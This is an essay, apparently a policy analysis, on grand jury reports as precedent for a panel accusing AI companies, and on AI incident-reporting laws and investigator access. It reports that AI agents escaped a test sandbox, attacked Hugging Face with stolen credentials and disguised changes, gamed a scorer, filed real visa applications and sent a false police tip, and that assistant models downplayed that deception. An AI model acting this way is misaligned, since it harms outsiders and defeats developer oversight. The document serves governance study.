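Two Supreme Court rulings allow American grand juries to accuse people on evidence that would be unacceptable for a verdict. In *Costello v. United States* (1956), the grand jury that indicted the mobster Frank Costello for tax evasion had heard only three investigators, who summarised what other people knew. At the trial, the government called 144 witnesses. The Court held that hearsay, or second-hand evidence, was enough for an indictment, because otherwise defendants could always demand a preliminary trial about the quality of the evidence.

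In *United States v. Williams* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that prosecutors need not show grand jurors evidence of innocence, even when it is substantial. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a duty to present both sides would turn an accusing body into a judging one. The Justice Department's manual tells prosecutors to disclose such evidence anyway, but a defendant cannot get an indictment dismissed because a prosecutor failed to do so.

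These rules are defensible because the accused can insist on a trial. At trial, the defence can challenge second-hand evidence and tell its side, and the prosecution has to meet a much higher standard of proof. The trial also makes up for the fact that an indictment gives no reasons and that judges are reluctant to review how the jurors reached it. Most federal defendants plead guilty, but they had the right to a trial. Random selection, short terms and the oath would be useful to a panel whether or not a trial followed.

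An AI company accused by the panel might have no adjudicator to hear its defense. For the process to be fair, the panel would then have to hear the company's side and check second-hand claims against the original records before accusing it. Scalia thought that weighing both sides before accusing would turn accusers into judges.

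## What happens when an accusation has no trial after it

American grand juries have sometimes published criticism of people they did not charge, in documents called grand jury reports. Such a report accuses someone of behaving badly but not criminally, so no trial follows. American judges have long disagreed about whether this is fair. An AI panel would be doing much the same thing if its accusations never reached an adjudicator.

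### The Schenectady highway report

In 1959 a grand jury in Schenectady County, New York, looked into allegations against the county's highway department. It found no evidence of corruption or any other crime, but it wrote a 19-page report, most of which criticised the department's practices as "contrary to the general interests of the public". The report named nobody, but it left little doubt about whom the jurors meant. The judge in charge, Charles Hughes, sealed all of it except one paragraph about the windows in the county jail. The jury's foreman, James Wood, went to court to make him publish the rest.

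Wood lost his case, *Matter of Wood v. Hughes* (1961), when New York's highest court ruled by four votes to three that a grand jury must either charge somebody with a crime or keep quiet. Judge Fuld, writing for the majority, reasoned narrowly that New York's grand juries had only the powers granted by the constitution and statutes, and that the 40 sections of the criminal code on grand juries never mentioned reports. The code did require grand jurors to inquire into "wilful and corrupt misconduct" by officials, but these jurors admitted they had found none.

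Fuld's broader objection matters more for an AI panel. An indictment accuses someone of breaking a known law and leads to a trial and, after a conviction, an appeal. A report instead accuses someone of falling short of whatever standards the grand jurors happen to hold, and no trial follows. Fuld called such a report "the first and last step of the judicial process". An official accused of wasting money cannot demand a trial to clear his name, because waste is not a crime.

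Fuld also thought that the public could not tell a report from an indictment, so the people criticised suffered the same disgrace without any of the protections. Secrecy made this worse because outsiders could not examine the evidence, and legal immunity made it worse because it gave grand jurors little reason to be careful. Fuld offered no evidence about what the public believes, but the claim is plausible, since few newspaper readers would stop to ask which kind of document a grand jury had issued.

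### The case for publishing

Chief Judge Desmond, dissenting in *Matter of Wood v. Hughes*, pointed out that New York's grand juries had been issuing reports for three centuries. Manhattan alone had about 500 on file, and judges there had refused only one. Newspapers and state commissions accused officials of misconduct all the time, which Desmond called "an occupational hazard of the uneasy trade of public service".

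Judge Froessel, the other dissenter to write an opinion, answered the "first and last step" argument by pointing to the steps that follow a report. A judge reads it before the public does and can reject it if it has no evidence behind it, comes from malice or makes unwarranted accusations. A higher court can then review the judge's decision.

This is only a partial answer, because the judge would be reading evidence that the grand jury had gathered in secret, and Froessel did not propose to let the accused add to it. A careful judge might stop a reckless report, but he would have trouble spotting a well-supported one that was wrong.

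Suppressing an accusation can also do harm. In 1926 some grand jurors in Baltimore alleged that the builders of a new high school had used different materials from those specified, and that the savings had gone to the contractor instead of the city. Maryland's highest court ordered the whole report struck from the record. Digges (1927) explained in *In Re Report of Grand Jury* that it made no difference whether the report was true, because the grand jury had no power to make it, though its truth might have mattered to parents at the school.

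Richard Kuh, an assistant district attorney in Manhattan, examined the arguments about grand jury reports in a 1955 article, "The Grand Jury 'Presentment': Foul Blow or Fair Play?". By "presentment" Kuh meant a report, not a criminal accusation of the medieval kind. The phrase "foul blow" came from a New York judge who in 1933 compared a report to a hit-and-run motorist, because gossip had already done the damage by the time the injured person could ask a court to suppress the report.

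Kuh replied to critics who thought that grand jury reports betrayed the jury's secrecy. *Grand Jury Reports* (Weinstein and Shaw, 1962), a defence of such reports by a Missouri judge and a prosecutor, reprints his history of them. English grand juries were already criticising constables, coroners and justices of the peace in the seventeenth century, as they were becoming a defence against despotism. In 1683 a grand jury in Chester accused the Earl of Macclesfield and other Whigs of disloyalty without indicting them. The Earl sued the jurors for libel, arguing that the law had never let a jury ruin a man's reputation "without possibility to clear it", and lost. The case shows that the practice is old, but its defenders can't easily rely on it, because the accusation was political and the Earl's objection had merit.

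Kuh also doubted that other investigators were any fairer. *Revealing Misconduct by Public Officials Through Grand Jury Reports* (Stern, 1987) cites his observation that nobody makes sure that legislative and executive committees treat people properly. But he thought prosecutors should not fall back on a report when they had enough evidence to charge someone and merely feared losing. A regulator with a difficult case might be similarly tempted to let an AI panel do the accusing.

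### New Jersey tries to have both

The best-known defence of grand jury reports comes from New Jersey. After an escape from the Camden County jail, a grand jury indicted the undersheriff and several guards, and published a report criticising the sheriff, whom it did not indict. The state's supreme court let the report stand in 1952. Chief Justice Arthur Vanderbilt argued that officials do many things that harm the public interest without being crimes, and that somebody ought to expose them. "No community desires to live a hairbreadth above the criminal level," he wrote. He was not much troubled that the sheriff had nowhere to reply, because he expected careful jurors and a supervising judge to keep false accusations out.

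A second case from Camden County gave the court reason to worry. Alfred Pierce, Camden's mayor and director of public safety, told the state's attorney general about illegal gambling, and in November 1959 the state police raided 17 places in the city. Pierce then asked for a grand jury to investigate the gamblers' links with the local police. Its report criticised Pierce, partly because the jurors could not understand why he had gone to the attorney general without first consulting the county prosecutor. *In Re Presentment by Camden Co. Grand Jury* (Francis, 1961) mentions in passing that the county prosecutor had drafted the report.

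The report became public on 7 June 1960. Two days later, Pierce's colleagues on the city commission removed him as director of public safety. He said his copy arrived in the mail on 15 June.

The court still allowed grand juries to issue reports. It thought a grand jury could properly tell the public that gambling was going on and that the police tolerated it, if the evidence was clear. But jurors could criticise a particular official only if his failure was inseparable from the problem they were reporting and the proof was conclusive. The official could read the full record of the grand jury's hearings and offer his own evidence. If the evidence then conflicted, the judge had to remove the criticism. The court struck out two of the passages about Pierce and sent the third back for a hearing.

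A New Jersey grand jury needed far stronger evidence to call a police director negligent than to charge him with taking bribes, for which probable cause was enough. The standards differed because a trial would test the bribery charge but not the accusation of negligence. An AI panel would need similarly strong evidence if no adjudicator would test its accusations.

Chief Justice Weintraub, Vanderbilt's successor, agreed with the result but doubted that the new rule could work. He did not see how evidence that nobody had cross-examined could often count as conclusive once the accused had offered any evidence in reply. He considered attaching the accused's sworn statement to the report so that readers could see both. He also considered following New York and telling grand juries to indict or be silent. He said he had no confident answer.

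### Giving the accused somewhere to go

Fuld had said that New York's legislature could allow reports if it did so clearly, and within a few years it did. According to Stern, the report must concern misconduct or neglect by a public servant and recommend removal or discipline. The grand jury must first give the official a chance to testify. A judge must then find that admissible evidence makes the findings more likely true than not. The official receives a copy while the report is sealed and can write a defence, which the court publishes as an appendix. He can also appeal, and the report stays sealed until the appeal is over.

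Some officials in Erie County challenged this law as unconstitutional. *In re the Second Report of the November, 1968 Grand Jury* (Fuld, 1970) upheld it, but held that officials must normally be able to read the grand jury's minutes before they answer. Otherwise they would be answering charges without knowing who made them or on what evidence. If the minutes must stay confidential, the judge has to reject the report. This could seriously constrain an AI panel, because the evidence might include another company's trade secrets or the name of an employee who spoke in confidence.

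One of the dissenters, Judge Breitel, was shocked that officials accused of no crime now had better protection than criminal defendants, who had much more at stake. The other, Judge Burke, objected that the law still did not define "neglect", so grand jurors would have to use their own ideas of good administration. Fuld himself had made that complaint in 1961.

Congress modelled its special grand juries on New York's law. Under the United States Code's *Sec. 3333* (2015), these may report on organised crime in their district, as long as they do not criticise an identified person. They may also report on non-criminal misconduct connected with organised criminal activity, but only misconduct by appointed officials. Anyone they name must have had the chance to testify and to call a reasonable number of witnesses. The official then has twenty days to file an answer, and the report stays sealed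 for at least thirty-one days after he receives it. A judge must again find the accusations more likely true than not. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reports of Special Grand Juries* adds that jurors should not open an investigation just to write a report, which has to come out of a criminal inquiry they were already conducting.

Congress deliberately limited the reports to appointed officials. Representative McCulloch, whom Stern quotes, told the House that a report on an appointed official works as a recommendation to the agency that employs him. The official can argue his case again there, so the report is no longer like an indictment that never reaches trial. A report on a mayor or governor has no such recipient. "To whom would the recommendation be made?" McCulloch asked. Some members also feared that grand juries would meddle in elections.

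Other members of Congress thought this was backwards. Representative Eckhardt argued that elected politicians have a platform from which to reply, unlike minor officials. Ed Koch, later mayor of New York, warned that the public would see Congress protecting itself. They were right that politicians can get a hearing in the press more easily, but that doesn't replace the kind of hearing McCulloch was talking about, before somebody who could reach a decision.

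In 1985 Alaska's legislature took up a grand jury's report about the governor. The jury had investigated a $10 million lease of office space for the state, which had gone to a partnership that included a major fundraiser for the governor. The jurors indicted nobody, but on 1 July they published a report that called the governor's administration unfit for office and recommended that the legislature begin impeachment proceedings. Critics accused them of shifting responsibility to others. A senate committee held about two weeks of hearings, at which the governor had a lawyer. It found substantial evidence of an impeachable offence, but not the clear and convincing evidence it had decided to require. On 5 August the full senate declined to act on the committee's findings and removed all criticism of the governor from its resolution.

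The governor had to answer a very public accusation, but he got a decision within five weeks. Stern still thinks the report went too far, because it hinted at crimes the jurors had chosen not to charge.

California's civil grand juries rely more on replies than on decisions. Each county appoints one every year, mainly to examine local government. When the jury publishes its findings, the agencies concerned must respond in writing, usually within 90 days, or 60 for an elected official. They must say whether they agree with each finding and what they will do about each recommendation, though they may refuse to act if they explain why. Jurors have an incentive to be careful because, as Stern notes, they can lose their legal immunity when they comment on someone they have not indicted.

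Requiring an agency to reply costs little and stops it from ignoring the criticism, but the agency still decides for itself whether the criticism is right. If an AI company replied to a panel by denying its accusation, the public would see both the accusation and the denial, and readers without technical knowledge might be unable to tell which was right.

### Private people and companies

Nearly all of these rules are about public officials. Even judges who supported grand jury reports usually thought private people should be exempt, and Stern describes the courts as uniform on this point. Unlike a private person, an official works for the public and accepts its scrutiny as part of the job.

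The one Manhattan report that a judge had refused was about a private industry. In 1958 and 1959, a grand jury heard some 200 witnesses on whether television quiz shows were dishonest. It indicted one person for perjury in its own hearings but found no crime in the way the shows were run, and it then wrote a report. In *In re the Third September, 1958 Grand Jury* (1959), Judge Schweitzer refused to accept the report because grand juries had no business criticising "public morals or business ethics". The report named no one, but he thought so few people made quiz shows that readers could easily identify the ones the jurors meant, and might also suspect producers who had done nothing wrong.

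The same would be true of AI. It has only a handful of frontier developers, so a report about an unnamed one would cast suspicion on all of them. Names can also leak. In 1952 a federal grand jury in New York accused unnamed union officials of being Communists. The next day, according to Stern, the foreman and the prosecutor gave the names to the press. A judge later struck the report from the record.

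In the quiz show case, a company that competed with one of the sponsors also filed a brief urging the judge to accept the report. Most of the brief was an attack on false advertising, and Schweitzer put it aside as irrelevant.

The public eventually learned about the quiz show fraud through Congress. Two committees asked for the grand jury's records, Schweitzer had the testimony typed up and sent to them, and they held public hearings that autumn. The jurors' opinions stayed secret, but their evidence reached people who could question the producers openly. An AI panel could likewise hand over its evidence when it did not feel able to accuse anyone, if some public body was willing to hold hearings.

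Pennsylvania's supreme court faced a harder case in 2018. A grand jury report had accused about 300 Catholic priests of sexually abusing children. Many of the priests were dead, and the law's time limits ruled out charges against most of the others. Some of the clergy it criticised asked the court to keep their names out. Pennsylvania already required a judge to find that the evidence supported such a report, and let the judge allow a written response, but the court decided that this was not enough. The state's constitution protects a person's reputation, and these men had not had a fair chance to contest the accusations before the grand jury made them. The report came out in August with their names blacked out. In December the court made the redactions permanent for eleven of them, because it saw no other way to protect their rights.

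Victims had good reason to be angry about this, since for many of them the report was the closest they would get to a trial. An earlier hearing might have kept the names in the report. A panel that decides on an accusation before hearing from the AI company could run into the same problem, and the company's name would usually be what the public most wanted to know.

Unlike a priest or a highway engineer, a large AI company has lawyers and a press office, and it can publish its own account of an incident on the day the panel reports. Its reputation also matters mostly for its financial value. So it would be wrong to conclude from these cases that nobody may criticise a company outside a courtroom.

 

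Two of the judges' complaints still apply. Fuld objected that grand jurors applied unwritten standards, and there is less law on how to test an AI model safely than on how to run a highway department. The panel could reduce this problem by accusing a company only of breaking a duty that existed before the incident, such as a legal requirement or a safety commitment the company had published. McCulloch's question about who receives the recommendation is harder to answer. An appointed official's employer can clear him, but a company's board is hardly neutral, so somebody else would have to decide whether to clear the company. Before that decision, customers and investors could react as quickly as Pierce's colleagues did.

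The rulings against reports also depend on the grand jury being part of a court. A panel set up by private organisations would not need a legislature's permission to publish criticism, but it would also lack a grand juror's immunity. An accused company could get a trial by suing the panel for defamation. But under American law, public figures must prove that a false statement was made knowingly or recklessly, and a well-known AI company would probably count as a public figure. The company could lose because the panel had been careful, without the court ever deciding whether the accusation was true.

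## Which AI incidents developers must report, and which they need not

Developers report AI incidents to government offices, mostly in confidence, and no law in force in December 2026 would send those reports to an accusing panel. California's law defines a reportable incident so narrowly that state officials thought the Hugging Face break-in fell outside it. A panel that opened today would have to work from what companies chose to publish and what employees, victims and other outsiders told it.

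Reporting laws would still matter to the panel. If it may accuse a company only of breaking a duty that existed before the incident, failing to report would be an obvious accusation, because a missed deadline is fairly easy to prove.

### California's four triggers

The first US law of this kind was the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report every "critical safety incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the definition, which has four triggers:

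- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. A California Assembly analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
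- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

Only the last trigger can apply before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, the first trigger would apply only if someone was injured as a result.

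### New York, Congress and Europe

New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the amended version adopts California's definition. Illinois has passed a law with essentially the same definition, and the New York and Illinois laws both take effect at the beginning of 2027. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no escape by an AI agent had yet clearly met this definition.

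A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would cover much more. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in. It also has four triggers, but only one requires harm. The other three are unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, except in a test designed to elicit such deception. The bill would override the state laws on incident reporting.

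The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains. Article 55, which matters most here, covers companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models. They must report "serious incidents", which the Act defines as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

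OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
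|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or the police or another suitable authority in 24-hour cases |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts at the beginning of 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force, with EU enforcement powers since August 2026 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
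| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 72 hours | The US Commerce Department |

### What the public gets to see

A developer's report under SB 53 can be very short. It must give the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office is required to review only the developers' reports.

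California exempts these reports from its public records law. Officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not list private panels. The California Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual summary, the first due on 1 January 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because the summary will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names, a panel could not use it to accuse anyone, though it might show whether incidents are becoming more common.

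European reports also go to officials, and the EU does not require developers to share the lessons with the rest of the industry. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, under the European Commission's published template for these reports, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. An accusing panel would need the same rule, because without it honest companies would supply most of the evidence against themselves.

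### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. The attack did not kill or injure anyone, so only the deception trigger could have applied. Arnold and Llerena examined each part of that trigger.

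The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got round its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. Or they may just have used every means available. In July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The scope of the exception for tests is also arguable. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads it as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, which seems closer to the wording. The exception covers tests designed to bring out the deception itself, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking skill in a closed environment.

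The requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. The break-in caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths.

The independent study in August found that the agents had mostly been trying to trick the automatic scorer, which makes the deception easier to argue. But a scorer is not quite the same as a developer's controls or monitoring, and the finding adds little evidence about catastrophic risk. The study also appeared three weeks after a report would have been due, since OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and a 15-day deadline would have run out on 4 August. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes developers settle difficult questions before they report, though reports are meant to help settle them.

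Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but considered the work unfinished. The governor had vetoed his previous bill, so he had needed one the governor would sign.

OpenAI notified the EU, but Hennis (2026) questions whether it had to in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The most plausible ground for requiring a report is serious harm to property. The OECD's catalogue of AI incidents counts the break-in as harm to property, but the EU requires the harm to be serious, and Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover this case. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not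 be.

The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient and has since asked both companies for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A panel still could not safely accuse a company of failing to report an incident like this one in Europe, because lawyers disagree about whether companies must report it.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the break-in as a loss of control, though the bill would be clearer if it said that an escape from a test environment counts. A report in July would have gained the public very little, because OpenAI admitted its role a day after discovering it. The bill could have made more difference in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If that counted as a loss of control, the government would have heard about it more than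 a month before the attack.

### Twenty visa applications and a false murder tip

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several incidents that had gone unnoticed for months. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. In a separate incident in July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

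Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September. According to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, it told the State Department on 8 October and notified the Philadelphia police at about the same time. The police complained of a roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip.

Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. The first visa application went unnoticed for about four months, and Anthropic then took perhaps two weeks to tell the State Department. California's deadline runs from discovery, so if SB 53 had covered these incidents, Anthropic would have met the deadline or come close. SB 53 probably did not cover them, because they caused no known injuries and any deception was aimed at the State Department and the police, whereas the law addresses models that deceive their developer.

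Other companies were slow to disclose incidents they knew about. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

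A single deadline would handle these cases badly because they need different remedies. A company that takes four months to notice an incident needs better monitoring, while one that knows about an incident for a month without disclosing it needs a reason to speak up. The threat of accusation by a panel could supply that reason. To judge both companies fairly, the panel would need to know when each incident happened, when the developer found out, and when the developer told the people affected.

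### Washington asks for immediate disclosure

The Trump administration responded to Anthropic's disclosures within a day. On 9 October the leaders of its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement left unclear how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be.

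The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of building a system through which AI companies would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). The meeting began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force builds on an accord that AI executives signed with President Trump in September, which he has called "morally binding".

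So American companies face a firm demand with no stated penalty. A panel might still be able to use the demand by accusing a company of breaking a promise its chief executive had signed, if the promise was specific enough.

### Control incidents and near misses

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance published on 16 October by three federal agencies: NIST, which sets technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, which protects civilian government networks and infrastructure. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments in which companies test AI models.

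The ten practices range from preparing for an incident to reporting it. The last three are to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information with the public. The definitions are the most useful part for the panel.

A control incident happens when one or more AI agents, without instruction, take significant actions that compromise the rules or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed, so they would not count as the main cause of a control incident.

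A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. If agents try to get past a security barrier and fail, that might be a near miss, but if they succeed, it is an incident even if they then do nothing.

The guidance therefore defines an incident by the breach of a control, while the OECD and the EU define it by harm. This changes how to classify the events that led up to the Hugging Face attack. Under a harm test, the escape in late May would have been a near miss if the agents had stopped there, but under the federal definition it was probably already an incident. The same is true of the outage inside OpenAI on 4 July. The visa applications would very likely count too, as Hoefer observes, although nobody hacked anything.

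This definition works well for deciding what the panel should read, because it includes failures that have not yet harmed anyone outside the company. It would work less well as a basis for accusations. It covers "implicit" policies as well as written ones, and a company could reasonably complain that it could not have known which policies the panel would consider implicit. The definition also depends on each developer's own rules, so a company that placed few restrictions on its agents would have few control incidents to report and might look safer than a stricter competitor.

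The agencies list severity scores for incidents as a subject for future work. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as unresolved.

### How much wider should the duty be?

GovAI makes seven recommendations, two of them about scope. It wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. The other five are independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, rules on what data developers must keep, trial safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly, and plans to fix what went wrong and share the lessons.

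Both changes in scope seem right. The Hugging Face attack, the visa applications and the police tip all came from models under test, and the warnings in May and June were the best chance to prevent the attack. Arnold and Llerena add that the state laws require so little information that covering many more incidents would give companies little extra work, and would reserve the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures.

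But the number of reports could be enormous. In late September AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026). Incidents are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask when one incident ends and another begins, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. It would be silly to file a separate report for each of the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face, but a single report might hide that several separate safeguards had failed.

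A panel of part-time members could not read tens of thousands of reports. It would make more sense for developers to send regular summaries of near misses to a regulator. The panel would then receive individual reports only when an incident affected an outsider or resembled an earlier one that the company had promised to fix. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports for less urgent matters.

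OpenAI has already written some reporting rules for itself. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how the company disclosed six more incidents in September, the earliest from October 2025, and announced a procedure for future ones. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and anyone who is overruled can take it to senior leaders. OpenAI says it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases will take longer and have no fixed deadline. These will generally involve other organisations, so they are the cases that would most interest an accusing panel.

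### Gaps that an accusing panel could not fill

A panel could promise to read every report from outsiders, whereas California's office may disregard a report from a member of the public. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI services in the cloud in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. The panel's promise would also give a company like Hugging Face a place to report an attack when it did not know whose agents had attacked it.

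The panel could not find incidents that nobody had noticed. The Philadelphia police could have complained about a false tip in July, but they would have had no reason to complain to an AI panel without evidence that an AI model had sent it. If the agent ran on a freely downloadable model, there might be no company to accuse even with that evidence. The developer of such a model often cannot see what users do with it. Matias and Zhang (2026) raise this problem with New York's law in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They mention University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. New York's law defines the models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them, but Matias and Zhang would pay more attention to how much an agent can do on its own, where people use it and which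 tools it has.

The panel also could not create reporting duties that the law lacks. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent escapes on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, and suggests that Congress could set up a reporting regime. Until Congress does, the panel could publish that Google took nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini, but it would struggle to name a US reporting rule that Google had broken.

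A panel might also make companies less willing to disclose incidents. Outsiders know about the visa applications because Anthropic reported them, and about OpenAI's six extra incidents because OpenAI published them. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. If the panel relied on voluntary disclosures, the first companies it accused would probably be those that had disclosed the most.

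## Getting sworn testimony and records from developers

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three outside researchers study some of its internal records. Their August 2026 report shows how much investigators can learn when a company gives them access. A panel without legal powers would also need the company's permission, and the company would have more reason to refuse because the panel could accuse it.

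### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including which models had taken part, how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was convenient for OpenAI, but it was also a good one, because the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to break into in the required way, which pushed agents towards cheating.

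OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The agreed questions were mostly about what the agents did, but an accusing panel would care most about these excluded subjects, because they concern what the company did.

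The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They found gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice to fill them, for a total of six days. They began with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, and had spoken to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

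The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, although OpenAI gave them more data on several occasions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR had recently said a full investigation would need: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. It gives the likely duration as weeks or months. OpenAI granted roughly half of the listed access for less than a week.

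Transcripts often ran to millions of words, so the researchers left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that a careful person probably would have avoided. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

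The assistants also tended to take the attackers' side. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The assistant's summary did not make the deception clear. A second assistant suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the assistants lying but could not rule it out. A panel would need people to check every passage an accusation depended on, preferably with help from a model that was not under investigation.

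### The next invitation

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the terms. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The researchers said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

The wish for future access may have mattered more than the redactions. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admitted they knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. This "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions, though they stood by their substantive claims. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) similarly acknowledged that METR's need for good relationships with companies had influenced the project's design,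 including a "silent exit option" for participants.

The researchers still thought the access was well worth having and called the exercise an excellent precedent. They had arrived during OpenAI's own investigation of the incident, and the staff they met were forthcoming. The blogger thezvi, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), was disappointed by OpenAI's report, which mostly confirmed what he already knew, and found the researchers' report far more revealing.

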